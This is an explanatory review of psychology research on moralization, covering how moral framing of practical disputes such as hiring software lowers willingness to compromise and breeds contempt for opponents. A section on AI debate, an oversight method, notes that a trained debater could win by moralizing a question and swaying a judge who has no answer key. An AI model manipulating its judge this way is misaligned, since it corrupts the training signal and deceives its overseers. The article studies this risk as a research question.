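# Moralizing a practical dispute: how it blocks compromise, discredits opponents and could sway the verdict in an AI debate

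## What it means to turn a practical dispute into a moral one

Moralization is the process by which people come to hold an attitude with more moral conviction, so that they treat what was once a question of cost or convenience as one of right and wrong. Psychologists have studied it mainly in political disputes, over subjects such as abortion, eating meat and, more recently, new technologies. They link it to less willingness to compromise and harsher views of opponents. It is also relevant to AI debate, a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. A debater may improve its chances of winning by turning a practical question into a moral one.

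### One ban, two arguments

Suppose a city receives more job applications than its staff can read, and a vendor offers software that scores and ranks the applicants. The council could let the software decide who gets an interview, or it could ban the software. It could also use the software but have an outside firm audit the scores each year and a staff member review each rejection.

A council member who wants the ban could argue that the licence is expensive and the audits would add to the bill. They could also argue that the software rejects some qualified applicants, more often in some groups than in others, so the city would lose good candidates and invite lawsuits. Reviewing every rejection, they could add, would take staff nearly as long as reading the applications themselves. A message like this, which argues for a position in terms of cost, feasibility and efficiency, is called a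 practical frame.

The same council member could instead argue for the ban by saying that the software discriminates, turning away qualified people because of the group they belong to. The council member could add that a city that knows this and uses the software anyway is complicit, and that no saving entitles it to treat its residents that way. This speech is a moral frame, which is a message that argues for a position in terms of right and wrong, for example by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty.

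Both speeches rest on the fact that the software makes mistakes, and makes more of them with some groups. In the practical speech, this is an error rate, which can be tolerable if the tradeoff is good enough. If audits halve the errors for a modest fee, audited use might be the best of the three options, and the speaker has a reason to change sides. In the moral speech, the errors are discrimination, so audits that halve them leave half of the discrimination in place, and the city now receives a yearly report documenting it. Audited use, the middle option, becomes a partial wrong. The colleague who defends it now looks willing to put up with some discrimination, when before she only had a different estimate of the tradeoffs.

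The moral speech could still be right. Discrimination in hiring is a serious wrong, but whether it rules out audited use of the software depends on facts about the software and the alternatives, which neither speech establishes.

The example closely resembles experiments reported in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022), in which Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues gave American adults messages against hiring algorithms. The practical message used words such as "costly" and "unfeasible", while the moral message used "immoral", "harmful" and "bias". In one task, participants also chose among six policies ranging from full use of the technology to none, which let the researchers measure willingness to compromise.

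### Moral conviction and its measurement

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines moral conviction as a person's belief that one of their attitudes reflects their core feelings or beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. The definition depends on how the person experiences the attitude, not on whether the attitude is morally correct or whether a philosopher would class the subject as moral.

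Researchers therefore measure moral conviction by asking people about it, and two questions have become standard. In the city's case, they would ask how much your feelings about hiring software are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and how much they are "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong". Respondents typically answer each on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and the researcher averages the two answers. The answers tend to be consistent with each other. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, a survey study covering same-sex marriage, gun control and capital punishment, the scale's reliability was between .83 and .87, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

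The method assumes that people can tell which of their attitudes are moral. Skitka and colleagues defend this assumption by citing developmental research in which children as young as 39 months reliably separated moral wrongs from breaches of convention. This is good evidence that people understand the distinction, but weaker evidence that adults accurately rate their own views on a particular policy, since they may call an attitude moral partly because it sounds better than calling it a preference.

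Skitka and colleagues sort attitudes into three domains. Preferences are matters of taste, and people readily tolerate others whose tastes differ. Conventions are rules that a group or an authority sets, and they apply only within its bounds. Americans, for example, think driving on the left is wrong in the United States but fine in Britain. People experience moral imperatives as binding whatever the local rules are. All three can turn up in the hiring dispute. One official likes conducting interviews. Another opposes the software because civil service rules call for a human reader, and would drop the objection if the rules changed. A third thinks it is wrong to let a machine reject people, and would think so in any city, whatever its rules.

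According to Skitka and colleagues, people tend to regard their moral convictions as objectively true, much like facts, and as valid for everyone. Morgan and Skitka pooled 21 issues from three studies and found that moral conviction correlated at .50 with perceived objectivity and at .44 with perceived universality (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). These correlations are substantial for survey research, but they do not establish that moral conviction makes a view seem objective. People may be more likely to call a view moral because they already see it as plain fact.

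People with moral convictions also defer less to authority. Before the US Supreme Court upheld the power of states to legalize physician-assisted suicide, researchers asked people how legitimate and fair they thought the Court was. The strength of people's moral conviction about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. In an experiment by Mullen and Nadler, participants read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They were more likely to steal the pen when the decision went against their moral convictions than when it agreed with them.

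Peers have less influence too. People ordinarily move toward the majority view because they want to belong or because they think the majority knows something. Those with strong moral convictions hold their position even when they must dissent in public. A court ruling that the hiring software is lawful, or a poll showing that most of the city approves of it, will not reassure a resident who opposes it out of moral conviction.

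*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review that draws on political psychology and neuroscience, adds that moral convictions resist cost-benefit analysis, the property that matters most for a dispute about costs. Offering a cheaper or better audit directly addresses the practical objection to hiring software, but it may seem irrelevant to someone who holds the moral objection.

### Why a strong attitude need not be a moral one

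An attitude can be strong but low in moral conviction. Psychologists who study attitude strength distinguish several dimensions, including importance (how much the person cares), certainty (how sure the person is), extremity (how far the position is from neutral) and centrality (how closely it is tied to the person's sense of self). The city's technology director may have spent months on the procurement, be certain that the software is a waste of money, care a lot about the outcome and want a complete ban, yet still answer "not at all" to both moral questions. A lower price could win the director over. A resident who has thought about the subject for ten minutes may have a milder, less certain view but see it as a matter of right and wrong.

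For this reason Skitka and colleagues reject studies that use importance as a stand-in for moral conviction. They report that attitude strength and directly measured moral conviction sometimes relate to other variables in opposite directions. Luttrell and Togans (2021) instead treat moralization as one more predictor of attitude strength. They followed people's attitudes over time and found that moralized attitudes tend to be more stable, though the effect varied by topic. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers measure moral conviction separately.

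An experiment can test the distinction more directly than a survey by checking whether a message affects moral conviction and attitude strength differently. Experimenters usually report such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so that readers can compare results from different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

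In the third experiment by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, with 1,015 participants, one group read the practical message against hiring algorithms and another read only a neutral description. The practical message made people more certain of their position (d = 0.20) and more extreme in it (d = 0.44), but lowered their moral conviction (d = −0.20). It had no significant effect on importance or centrality. If moral conviction were just another measure of attitude strength, it should have risen along with certainty and extremity.

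The topic of a dispute does not determine whether people see it as moral, either. Skitka and colleagues criticize a study of the 2004 US presidential election because its researchers assumed, without asking voters, that abortion and gay marriage were moral issues and that the Iraq war and the economy were not. Many voters would have disagreed. About 31 percent of Americans say that abortion is not a moral issue, and many people had moral views about the war.

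Issues also move between domains over time. Smoking went from a matter of taste to a moral issue over some fifty or sixty years. Early restrictions on abortion in the United States grew out of concerns about medical licensing and doctors' wish to hold off competition from midwives and homeopaths. People can also disagree about the domain at a single council meeting, where some see hiring software as an ordinary purchase and others see it as an injustice. "Practical dispute" is therefore shorthand for a dispute in which most participants hold their positions with little moral conviction.

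### Moralization, moral reframing and moral argument

Turning a practical dispute into a moral one can refer to three things that are easy to confuse: a change in someone's attitude, a technique of persuasion, and a piece of reasoning that can be good or bad.

*The what, how, and why of moralization* (Rhee, Schein and Bastian, 2019) describes moralization as a change in attitude that moves an issue from lesser to greater moral significance. Skitka and colleagues divide this change into two steps. In moral recognition, a person first notices that an issue might have a moral side, as when an official who thought of recruitment software as office equipment learns that it treats groups differently. In moral amplification, a person who already felt some moral unease comes to feel it more strongly. Researchers know much less about the reverse process, de-moralization, in which moral conviction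 about an issue falls.

People can moralize an issue without reading or hearing an argument about it. Wisneski and Skitka showed some participants pictures of aborted fetuses and others either neutral pictures or disgusting ones unrelated to abortion. Moral conviction about abortion rose only among those who saw the fetuses, and only when the pictures stayed on the screen long enough for people to know what they had seen.

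In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) use the term for presenting a position that an audience would normally reject in a way that fits the audience's moral values. Advocates usually argue from their own values instead, which leaves opponents unmoved or offends them. In Feinberg and Willer's example, American conservatives are more likely to support same-sex marriage if advocates describe gay Americans as proud and patriotic than if advocates say they deserve equal rights.

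A speaker arguing for the hiring ban to councillors who prize loyalty might drop the language of equality and say that the software turns away veterans whose careers do not fit its template. The speaker need not rank loyalty high themselves. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals whether they would use such a message, and found that reluctance to do so came from concerns about integrity.

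A moral argument is sound only if its premises are true and support its conclusion. For the ban, the premises would include that the software rejects qualified people because of their group, and that audits and human review cannot reduce these rejections to a level the city could justify. People can check both claims. An argument's soundness doesn't depend on how strongly its audience reacts, so evidence that a message raised moral conviction is not evidence that its reasoning was good or bad.

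### AI debate and the missing answer key

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which system wins. The game is zero-sum, so one system can win only if the other loses. Developers can use the verdict to train the debaters, which play against copies of themselves and learn whatever wins. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that, in such a game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, honesty becomes the winning strategy, and a judge can supervise debaters who know far more than the judge does.

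Developers have practical reasons to want this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a debate gives a weaker judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger model's answer than reading the answer alone. When a model is trained on these rewards, a judge's mistake affects more than the single case, because the model learns from it.

Early work on AI debate already included questions of value and policy. One sample question in the original proposal is whether to interview a job applicant, given her résumé and links to her past work. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, lists deciding which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial as a possible use. Irving and colleagues had doubts about such questions. They thought a person could easily believe that debate works for telling a picture of a cat from one of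 a dog and still be sceptical about complex moral questions. They also asked whether argument could move human judges away from initial moral sentiments that were wrong.

That worry is hard to test without an answer key. Most debate experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can count how often the judge is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead used moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, where no one has a correct answer to appeal to, so they could record who won but not compute the judge's accuracy. They still argue for studying such questions, because poor training signals there could amplify bias or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

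One way theorists get around the problem is by letting human judgment set the standard. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes work in which a computation occasionally draws on human judgments, which the theory treats as defining what is correct. This gives the mathematics a definite standard, but it doesn't help when the wording of an argument changes the judgment. If two debaters argued over the city's hiring software, a judge might prefer audited use after hearing about error rates and the ban after hearing about complicity. Nobody could check either verdict against an answer key, and training would reward whichever debater had won.

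## Survey evidence that moral conviction goes with refusal of compromise

In the hiring example, the moral speech made audited use of the software seem partly wrong rather than a sensible middle option. If people with moral convictions generally see middle options this way, they should accept fewer of them than other people do, even when their opinions are no more extreme. *No Compromise*, by the political scientist Timothy Ryan (2017), reports three studies that fit this prediction. People with moralized attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. Ryan's 2014 dissertation, also called *No Compromise*, describes an earlier version of the research with four studies. All the figures for his studies below come from the dissertation.

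### Practical issues that many people already see as moral

Political scientists have often sorted issues by topic, treating abortion and same-sex marriage as moral and budgets, taxes and pensions as economic. Ryan checked this against a nationally representative online survey of 1,314 Americans, run in February 2012 by the American National Election Studies, an academic survey program. Respondents chose the most and least important issues from a list of ten, then answered a moral conviction question about both and about a third issue picked at random. The random picks allow the fairest comparison between issues because respondents didn't choose them.

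Education had the highest average moral conviction, and health care ranked above abortion. The budget deficit came last, but its average was only 0.17 below education's on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be about two-thirds of a step on a five-point scale. The ranking is imprecise because some issues had only about 80 randomly assigned respondents. On many of the ten issues, sizeable groups chose each end of the scale, so the topic is a poor guide to whether a given person sees it as moral.

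The gap between issues can be much wider than 0.17, depending on which issues the survey covers. Ryan also surveyed a group of students and a group of online workers about five issues. Moral conviction about same-sex marriage averaged 0.75 among the students and 0.70 among the online workers, while conviction about collective bargaining rights averaged 0.33 and 0.41. Most people see some disputes as mainly practical, though a minority reported strong moral conviction even about collective bargaining.

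Moral conviction was also only loosely related to how important people thought an issue was. Only 16 respondents in the national survey named abortion as the most important issue facing the country, but 14 of them gave the highest possible answer on moral conviction. Moral conviction was not mainly a matter of religion or conservatism either. Church attendance explained less than 3 percent of the differences in how much people moralized issues overall, and strong Democrats scored slightly higher than strong Republicans.

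### Approval of compromise

The same national survey included two questions about compromise in general. Respondents said whether they preferred a president who "compromises to get things done" or one who sticks to principles no matter what, and later answered the same question about a member of Congress. Ryan averaged each person's three moral conviction answers to measure their general tendency to moralize. Controlling for party, ideology, political knowledge, religion, age, gender and education, he found that people with a stronger tendency were less likely to choose the compromiser.

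Ryan's estimates imply a fairly large difference. If someone with no tendency to moralize had a 50 percent chance of choosing the representative who compromises, an otherwise identical person with the strongest tendency would have about a 33 percent chance. For a president the figure would be about 36 percent, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Conservatism was even more strongly associated with refusing compromise, which Ryan thinks probably reflects the politics of the time, when Republicans were firmly resisting Democratic policies.

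People often support compromise more in general than on specific issues. In a 2007 Pew Research Center poll that Ryan cites, 75 percent said they admired political leaders who were willing to compromise. In the same poll, support for compromise on the environment, illegal immigration, federal taxes and abortion ranged from 25 to 54 percent.

In his second study, Ryan therefore asked 217 students and 472 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about specific compromises. They first gave their positions on Social Security, collective bargaining, stem cell research, same-sex marriage and American troops in Afghanistan. For each issue, he recorded how extreme their position was, how important the issue was to them, how much its outcome would affect them personally and how much moral conviction they had about it. Later in the survey, he asked them, without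 warning, to rate a compromise on each issue. For Social Security, which faced a funding shortfall, the compromise would both end some tax deductions and reduce benefits for people more than five years from retirement.

Each person answered about five issues, so the analysis could compare their reactions on issues they saw as moral with their reactions on issues they did not. Approval of the compromise was lower where moral conviction was higher, with a difference of a little less than one point on a seven-point scale between the lowest and highest levels of conviction.

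The third study tested whether this also applies to people's choice of politicians. In 2013, a nationally representative sample of 1,345 Americans gave their views on cutting Social Security benefits and then rated two congressional candidates who agreed with them. The candidates held the same positions, but one was willing to negotiate on a single policy. For respondents who favored cuts, for instance, both candidates were fairly conservative Republicans who supported lower payments and a higher retirement age, but one would negotiate over raising taxes on businesses. Ryan subtracted each person's support for the unyielding candidate from their support for the flexible one.

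The table shows his estimates for both studies. Each number is the difference in the outcome, as a fraction of its full scale, between attitudes at the lowest and highest levels of a feature, with the other three features held constant.

| Outcome and sample | Moral conviction | Extremity | Importance | Personal relevance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approval of specific compromises, students | −0.145 | −0.187 | −0.170 | −0.004 |
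| Approval of specific compromises, online workers | −0.123 | −0.198 | −0.059 | 0.009 |
| Preference for the flexible candidate, national sample | −0.108 | −0.130 | −0.032 | −0.024 |

Moral conviction and extremity predicted refusal to compromise in all three samples. Importance clearly predicted it only among the students. Personal relevance, or how much people thought a decision would affect them, did not predict it in any sample.

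The candidate result is firmer for opponents of cuts than for supporters. Among respondents who saw the version written for opponents, the estimate for moral conviction was −0.108 and statistically significant. In the much smaller group that saw the version for supporters, it was −0.073 and could easily have arisen by chance.

### Following rules and turning down money

Ryan explains these results by distinguishing two ways of judging a proposal. People usually weigh gains against losses, so they accept a concession if something else makes up for it. When they hold an attitude with moral conviction, they treat it more like a rule, and a gain elsewhere does not make up for breaking it. He cites an experiment by Ritov and Baron in which participants considered opening a dam, which would save twenty species of fish but kill off two others. Many refused because they did not want to cause the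 death of any species.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning deontological, meaning that people judge an act by duties and prohibitions instead of by its results. Ryan thinks people with moral convictions still consider results but give costs and benefits much less weight.

His fourth study offered the respondents from the candidate study a small payment, but only if a political group on the other side also received money, so refusing to help the group meant giving up the payment. The group was Tea Party Patriots, a conservative organization, for people who opposed Social Security cuts, and the Progressive Change Campaign Committee for people who favored them. Respondents chose among five options: $4 for themselves and $5 for the group, $3 and $3.50, $2 each, $1 and 50 cents, or nothing for either.

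Someone who cared only about their own money would take the $4. When the donation would go to the Tea Party group, 65 percent of people took nothing and 21 percent took the full amount. When it would go to the progressive group, 44 percent took nothing and 32 percent took the full amount. People with more moral conviction about Social Security tended to accept less, but the evidence was borderline once Ryan controlled for the other features of the attitude (p-values between .05 and .08). When Ryan instead compared refusing everything with taking the full payment, going from the lowest to the highest moral conviction roughly doubled the odds of refusal, a statistically significant result.

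This is limited evidence of rule-following, because a person carefully comparing consequences could also turn down a sum as small as $4 to keep $5 from going to a group they think does harm. The deal also changed nothing about Social Security, so it resembled a compromise only in that both sides would gain. A better test would raise the payment and see who kept refusing, since someone following a strict rule would refuse much larger sums than someone comparing consequences.

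In another chapter of the dissertation, Ryan reports three studies in which people with moral convictions rejected arguments about a policy's costs and benefits and did not change their opinions when the information went against them. He suspects that the mind first handles an attitude as a rule, and that the person then experiences it as a matter of right and wrong. If he is right, the moral conviction questions detect rule-following without measuring its cause, and persuading listeners to call an issue moral might not make them any less willing to compromise.

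### Extremity, importance and a taste for absolutes

Part of the link arises because people with moral convictions also tend to have extreme opinions, which leaves them further from the middle. In the candidate study, the association between moral conviction and rejecting the flexible candidate was −0.219 before Ryan controlled for extremity, importance and personal relevance, and −0.108 afterwards. The controls also cut the association by about half in the payment study. Extremity doesn't fully explain the link, because the remaining association in the candidate study is nearly as large as the association with extremity.

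The controls are imperfect, however. Ryan used two or three questions to measure moral conviction but only one each for importance and personal relevance. A single question measures an attitude with more error, so some of the effect of caring about an issue could show up as an effect of moral conviction. He repeated the study of specific compromises with a single moral conviction question and got the same result, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the error in the other measures.

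The survey itself might also have created the link. After telling a researcher that an issue is a matter of right and wrong, a person might reject a compromise a few minutes later just to seem consistent. Several weeks after the study of specific compromises, some of its participants rated compromises on some of the same issues in a separate laboratory study about political conversations. Their earlier moral conviction still predicted opposition, while none of the other three measures did so significantly. A wish to seem consistent is unlikely to explain this result after such a long gap.

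Some people may simply like absolutes. *The roots of intolerance and opposition to compromise* treats absolutism as a psychological predisposition that varies from person to person. Absolutists are more likely to hold extreme opinions, show intolerance toward political disagreement and punish politicians who compromise. An absolutist would probably call many issues moral and reject many compromises, even if neither caused the other.

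Absolutism could explain the results on compromise in general, where Ryan compared people who moralize a lot with people who moralize little. It explains the results on specific compromises much less well, because those come from comparing each person's reactions across issues, and a person's general absolutism is the same whether the issue is stem cells or Social Security. It could still matter if absolutists are rigid only about particular subjects. The studies of candidates and payments asked each person about just one issue, and they controlled for party and church attendance but not for absolutism. The best evidence against a personality explanation therefore comes from students and online workers, and the nationally representative samples cannot confirm it.

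*Humanitarianism, Egalitarianism, and Public Support for Political Compromise* calls moral conviction perhaps the most prominent explanation of attitudes to compromise, but also lists rivals, including loss aversion, hostility to government, social identity, anger and a sense of threat. Comparing the same person's answers across issues controls for the first three to the extent that they are stable. It does not control for anger or threat, which can be strong on one issue and absent on another. Moral conviction may also work partly through anger, since Ryan found that people with more conviction were angrier at those who disagreed. If so, controlling for anger would hide some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

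### Following people over time

Surveys that question the same people more than once can show whether refusal of compromise rises as an attitude becomes more moral. In *How Partisan Media Influences Aversion to Political Compromise*, Suh, Shah and Wagner (2025) surveyed a national panel of about 1,800 Americans around the 2022 midterm elections and again the following spring. Respondents rated their moral conviction about an issue they considered important and said whether lawmakers should look for opportunities to compromise. The analysis used only changes within each person, which removes the influence of stable traits such as upbringing or a tendency to think in absolutes.

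Suh and colleagues found that when a person's moral conviction rose by one point on a five-point scale, their aversion to compromise rose by 0.04 points, also on a five-point scale, after controlling for changes in how certain and how extreme the attitude was. The relationship was statistically significant but tiny. If someone went from seeing no moral side to an issue to seeing it as entirely moral, we would expect their aversion to compromise to rise by only 0.16 points. The study may understate the link because it matched conviction about one issue with opinions about compromise in general, whereas Ryan asked about compromises on the same issues that people had rated. It also measured conviction and aversion to compromise at the same two times, so it cannot show which changed first.

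Some people in this panel came to see practical issues in more moral terms. Respondents who increased their use of right-leaning partisan media by one point on a five-point scale gained about half a point of moral conviction about taxes, slightly more than they gained about abortion. Greater use of left-leaning media was associated with more moral conviction about the war in Ukraine and less about abortion. People do not choose their media at random, so these figures do not prove that the coverage caused the changes.

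An earlier panel survey by Suh and colleagues suggests that refusal of compromise can fade quickly. They asked residents of Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, shortly before the 2020 presidential election and again in December, whether lawmakers should stick to their principles or compromise. About a fifth changed their answer, 266 of them from principles to compromise and 104 the other way. The shift took only about six weeks, so a fixed personality trait could not explain it, but the end of a hard-fought campaign might.

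In *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*, Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015) studied what makes moral conviction grow. They surveyed 1,513 eligible voters in September 2012 and contacted them again before the election, measuring moral conviction about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney rather than about policies. People who initially felt more enthusiastic about their preferred candidate later gained more moral conviction about him, and people who felt more hostile to the other candidate gained more moral conviction about that one. People who began with strong moral conviction also became more enthusiastic or more hostile.

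Brandt and colleagues also asked what effects each candidate's victory would have and how harmful or beneficial those effects would be. Across the whole sample, these beliefs did not predict later changes in moral conviction, but people with stronger moral conviction came to expect greater benefits from their own candidate. This suggests that in a practical dispute, people may revise their estimates of harms and benefits to suit a conviction they already hold. However, fewer than half of the participants completed the second survey, and beliefs about benefits did predict changes in moral conviction when the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately.

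Moral conviction may also grow when society looks divided. D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg (2024), in *How perceived polarization predicts attitude moralization (and vice versa)*, surveyed supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump four times, from a month before the 2020 election until just after the inauguration. The final sample was 541 people, about half of those who started, according to Dolan's (2024) news report on the study, *New research unravels the troubling link between polarization and attitude moralization*. The topics included mask mandates and climate policy, where people often disagree about costs and effectiveness.

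In the 2024 study, when participants came to see society as more polarized, they also became more likely to think that the other side meant to cause harm and to feel anger, contempt or disgust. As those reactions grew, so did their moral conviction. This fits with three earlier experiments on moralization as an emotional defense of values, reported in *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts* (D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg, 2021). The 2024 study also found that stronger moral conviction predicted a greater sense of polarization later. D'Amore told Dolan that this second result was exploratory, and that both polarization and moralization may weaken at times, such as after an election.

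*Varieties of Values*, a 2024 article in the *American Political Science Review*, gives some reason to expect that moral conviction would add to polarization. It covers 21 values in a representative survey of Americans, including an experiment that randomly varied the attributes of the people whom respondents evaluated. Disagreement over a value divided people more when Americans tend to see that value as highly moral. Because the attributes were varied at random, the experiment shows that the disagreement itself had an effect. But highly moral values may differ from the rest in other ways, so the experiment can't establish that their moral character made the effect larger.

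This evidence leaves open whether refusing a compromise can itself produce moral conviction. Suppose a council member votes against audited use of the hiring software because it costs too much. Colleagues accuse her of blocking a reasonable deal, and by the next meeting she says she voted on principle and believes it. A survey taken after that meeting would find both strong moral conviction and refusal of compromise, although the refusal came first. Refusals could also strengthen moral conviction indirectly, if repeated failures to reach a deal made politics look more polarized and so encouraged people to moralize.

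Ryan's follow-up several weeks later does not rule this out, because participants may already have opposed compromise on those issues when he first measured their moral conviction. The 2012 and 2020 election panels did not test it either, because they tracked candidates, emotions and perceived polarization. A panel could test it by asking people about a specific compromise at each stage and checking both whether refusal predicts later conviction and whether conviction predicts later refusal. Even then, an event between surveys, such as a scandal involving the software, could increase both. To isolate the effect of moralization, researchers would have to lead a randomly chosen group to see an issue in more moral terms, then offer everyone the same compromise.

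## How disagreement becomes a judgment of the opponent's character

Someone who thinks the hiring software is unjust finds it hard to attribute a colleague's support for it to a different estimate of the costs. Bauman and Helzer (2023), in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*, trace this difficulty to the sense that moral convictions are objective and bind everyone. On that view, taste, local custom or instructions from the mayor can't excuse the colleague's support, so she seems either to miss an obvious wrong or not to care about it.

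Bauman and Helzer also draw on research into how people explain one another's behavior. Psychologists call a setting with clear shared rules, such as a funeral, a strong situation. A mourner who sits quietly reveals little about his character, because nearly everyone does the same, but one who tells jokes seems to reveal a lot. If people treat moral questions as strong situations, they will give someone little credit for the right answer but see a wrong one as a sign of a lasting flaw. Moral disagreement should then damage a relationship more than moral agreement helps it. As partial support, they cite Guglielmo and Malle, who found that people blame bad behavior more intensely than they praise equally good behavior.

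Being thought to have a bad character also damages a person's standing. Goodwin and colleagues found that when people choose friends, partners and coworkers, they care more about whether someone is honest, loyal and fair than about whether the person is warm or sociable. So a councillor may find it harder to win allies for her next proposal if her colleagues think she is indifferent to discrimination than if they think she is dull.

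*Partisan Animosity as Blame* proposes that hostility between political parties is a form of moral blame. On this theory, liberals and conservatives blame each other for different offenses but apply the same tests, such as whether the offender acted intentionally. The speaker who gives the moral speech for the hiring ban appeals to that test by accusing the city of using the software despite knowing about its errors.

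### Keeping a distance from people who disagree

The classic evidence comes from four studies that Skitka, Bauman and Sargis published in 2005. In the first, people named an issue they considered pressing, rated their moral conviction about it, and said how much they would welcome a partner, friend or colleague who took the other side. In the second, the researchers chose the issues. The issues across the two surveys included abortion and capital punishment, but also nuclear power, where much of the argument is about cost and safety. People with more moral conviction wanted less to do with those who disagreed, even after the researchers controlled for attitude strength. They were less comfortable with such a person even as a shopkeeper or doctor, whose opinion about nuclear power hardly matters to the job.

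The third study measured how far students chose to sit from someone whose view on abortion they had been told. The students had rated their own views in class at the start of the semester. Later, each came to a laboratory expecting to meet another student, who the experimenter said was strongly pro-choice. The participant then entered a room where a jacket and a book bag lay on a chair near the center, with more chairs stacked against the wall. The experimenter pretended to be surprised that the other student was missing, asked the participant to take a chair and get settled, and left to look for the student. On returning, the experimenter measured the gap between the two chairs.

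Pro-life participants with more moral conviction put their chairs farther from the pro-choice stranger, while pro-choice participants with more moral conviction put theirs closer. Moral conviction thus seems to attract people to allies as well as repel them from opponents. The researchers measured conviction rather than creating it, so the study cannot prove that conviction caused the distance. But the students probably weren't trying to seem consistent, since they had answered the questions long before and did not know anyone would measure where they sat. According to Bauman and Helzer, Wright and colleagues later replicated the result and found similar effects with a pro-life stranger and with other issues.

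In the fourth study, groups discussed an issue and tried to agree on a procedure for settling it. Groups whose members disagreed about an issue they saw as moral showed less goodwill and cooperation than like-minded groups, and had more trouble finding a procedure. This is a serious problem for a practical dispute, because people who cannot agree on an answer can often still agree on how to choose one. The council could hold a vote or let an independent auditor decide about the software, but only if its members can agree on who should decide.

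A later experiment by Bauman and Skitka, which Skitka and colleagues describe, suggests why procedures lose their appeal. It varied whether participants had a say in how their group divided a donation, and whether the charity's aims matched or opposed their views on abortion. Participants thought it was fairer to have a say, but those with strong moral conviction judged the choice of charity only by whether the charity supported their side.

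The link between moral conviction and distance has held up fairly well. Skitka and colleagues report that it appears in China as well as the United States, and that children and adolescents are also less accepting of disagreement on matters they classify as moral. The link is stronger when people are mentally busy and weaker when they are in a mindful state, which suggests the reaction is largely automatic. A study by Bizumic and colleagues found no relationship between moral conviction and prejudice, but it did not record whether participants agreed with the people they were judging. If conviction draws people toward allies and away from opponents, mixing the two groups could hide both effects.

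Someone might sit farther from an opponent just to avoid an awkward conversation, so distance alone does not show that people think badly of an opponent's character. Feelings toward opponents are more direct evidence.

### Anger, disgust and blame

The students and online workers who judged specific compromises for Ryan also reported how they felt about "people who disagree with you about this issue." He again compared each person's answers across issues, with the same controls. Between the lowest and highest levels of moral conviction, anger rose by 16 percent of the scale among students and 17 percent among online workers. Disgust rose by 17 and 21 percent, respectively. Holding an extreme position made less difference to either emotion.

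Fear showed a different pattern, rising by 6 percent of the scale among the online workers but only 2 percent among the students, and the smaller rise could easily have been chance. People who merely thought their opponents would do damage might be expected to fear them. Anger and disgust, which Ryan describes as punitive, fit better with the belief that opponents deserve blame. Respect for opponents fell by 6 percent of the scale among the students and 11 percent among the online workers.

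The pattern also held for economic issues. People with the strongest moral conviction about collective bargaining were angrier at those who disagreed than people with the weakest conviction were. The gap was 24 percent of the scale among students and 29 percent among online workers. Both figures compare different people, so part of the gap may arise because some people both moralize readily and anger easily. The direction of cause is also uncertain in all these findings, because anger and disgust can increase moral conviction.

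In the 2012 national survey, respondents also said how responsible they thought Democrats and Republicans each were for the poor economy of the preceding years. Ryan used blame of the other party as a measure of hostility, because he thought the answers would reflect feelings about the party more than a detached view of the economy. He expected people who moralized more issues to be more one-sided in their blame, and he concluded cautiously that moral conviction "may be related to political extremism and hostility." Skitka and colleagues cite later research in which people who moralized politics in general reported more anger, prejudice and incivility toward the other party's supporters.

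A low opinion of someone's morals can carry over to matters outside politics. In *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, partisans felt less empathy for members of the other side who were suffering for reasons unrelated to politics. The gap depended partly on judging the other person to be immoral, not just on disliking them. Liberals accounted for most of the effect in the first study, but the sample was too small to establish a difference between liberals and conservatives.

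### Exaggerated beliefs about the other side's morals

People seem to underestimate their political opponents' morals. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as homicide, embezzlement and child pornography. In one survey, 346 Democrats and Republicans said whether the average member of each party would call seven such acts acceptable or immoral. They expected people on their own side to condemn 6.62 of the seven and opponents to condemn 5.28, a large difference (d = 0.79). Participants themselves condemned 6.60 on average.

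In a second survey, about 700 people estimated, on average, that 23 percent of their opponents approved of such acts. A Scientific American article about the research puts the true figure below 5 percent for both parties. Half the participants could earn a 50-cent bonus for accuracy, but their estimates were not significantly better, so exaggeration for show probably doesn't fully explain the error.

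However, participants also thought that 13 percent of their own side approved. A good part of the error therefore has nothing to do with opponents and may reflect how badly people estimate small percentages. The partisan part is the gap of about 10 percentage points between the two estimates. Most participants also recognized that most of their opponents condemn these acts.

The beliefs were surprisingly easy to change. Puryear and colleagues described a political opponent named Jeff to 202 people and told half of them that he considered six obvious wrongs immoral. Those who were told this dehumanized Jeff less, meaning they were less likely to describe him as irrational or lacking in self-restraint, although 71 percent of participants in a pilot study had said that such information would not change their view of a person. In later experiments, similar information made people less likely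 to opt out of working with an opponent and improved their view of the whole opposing party.

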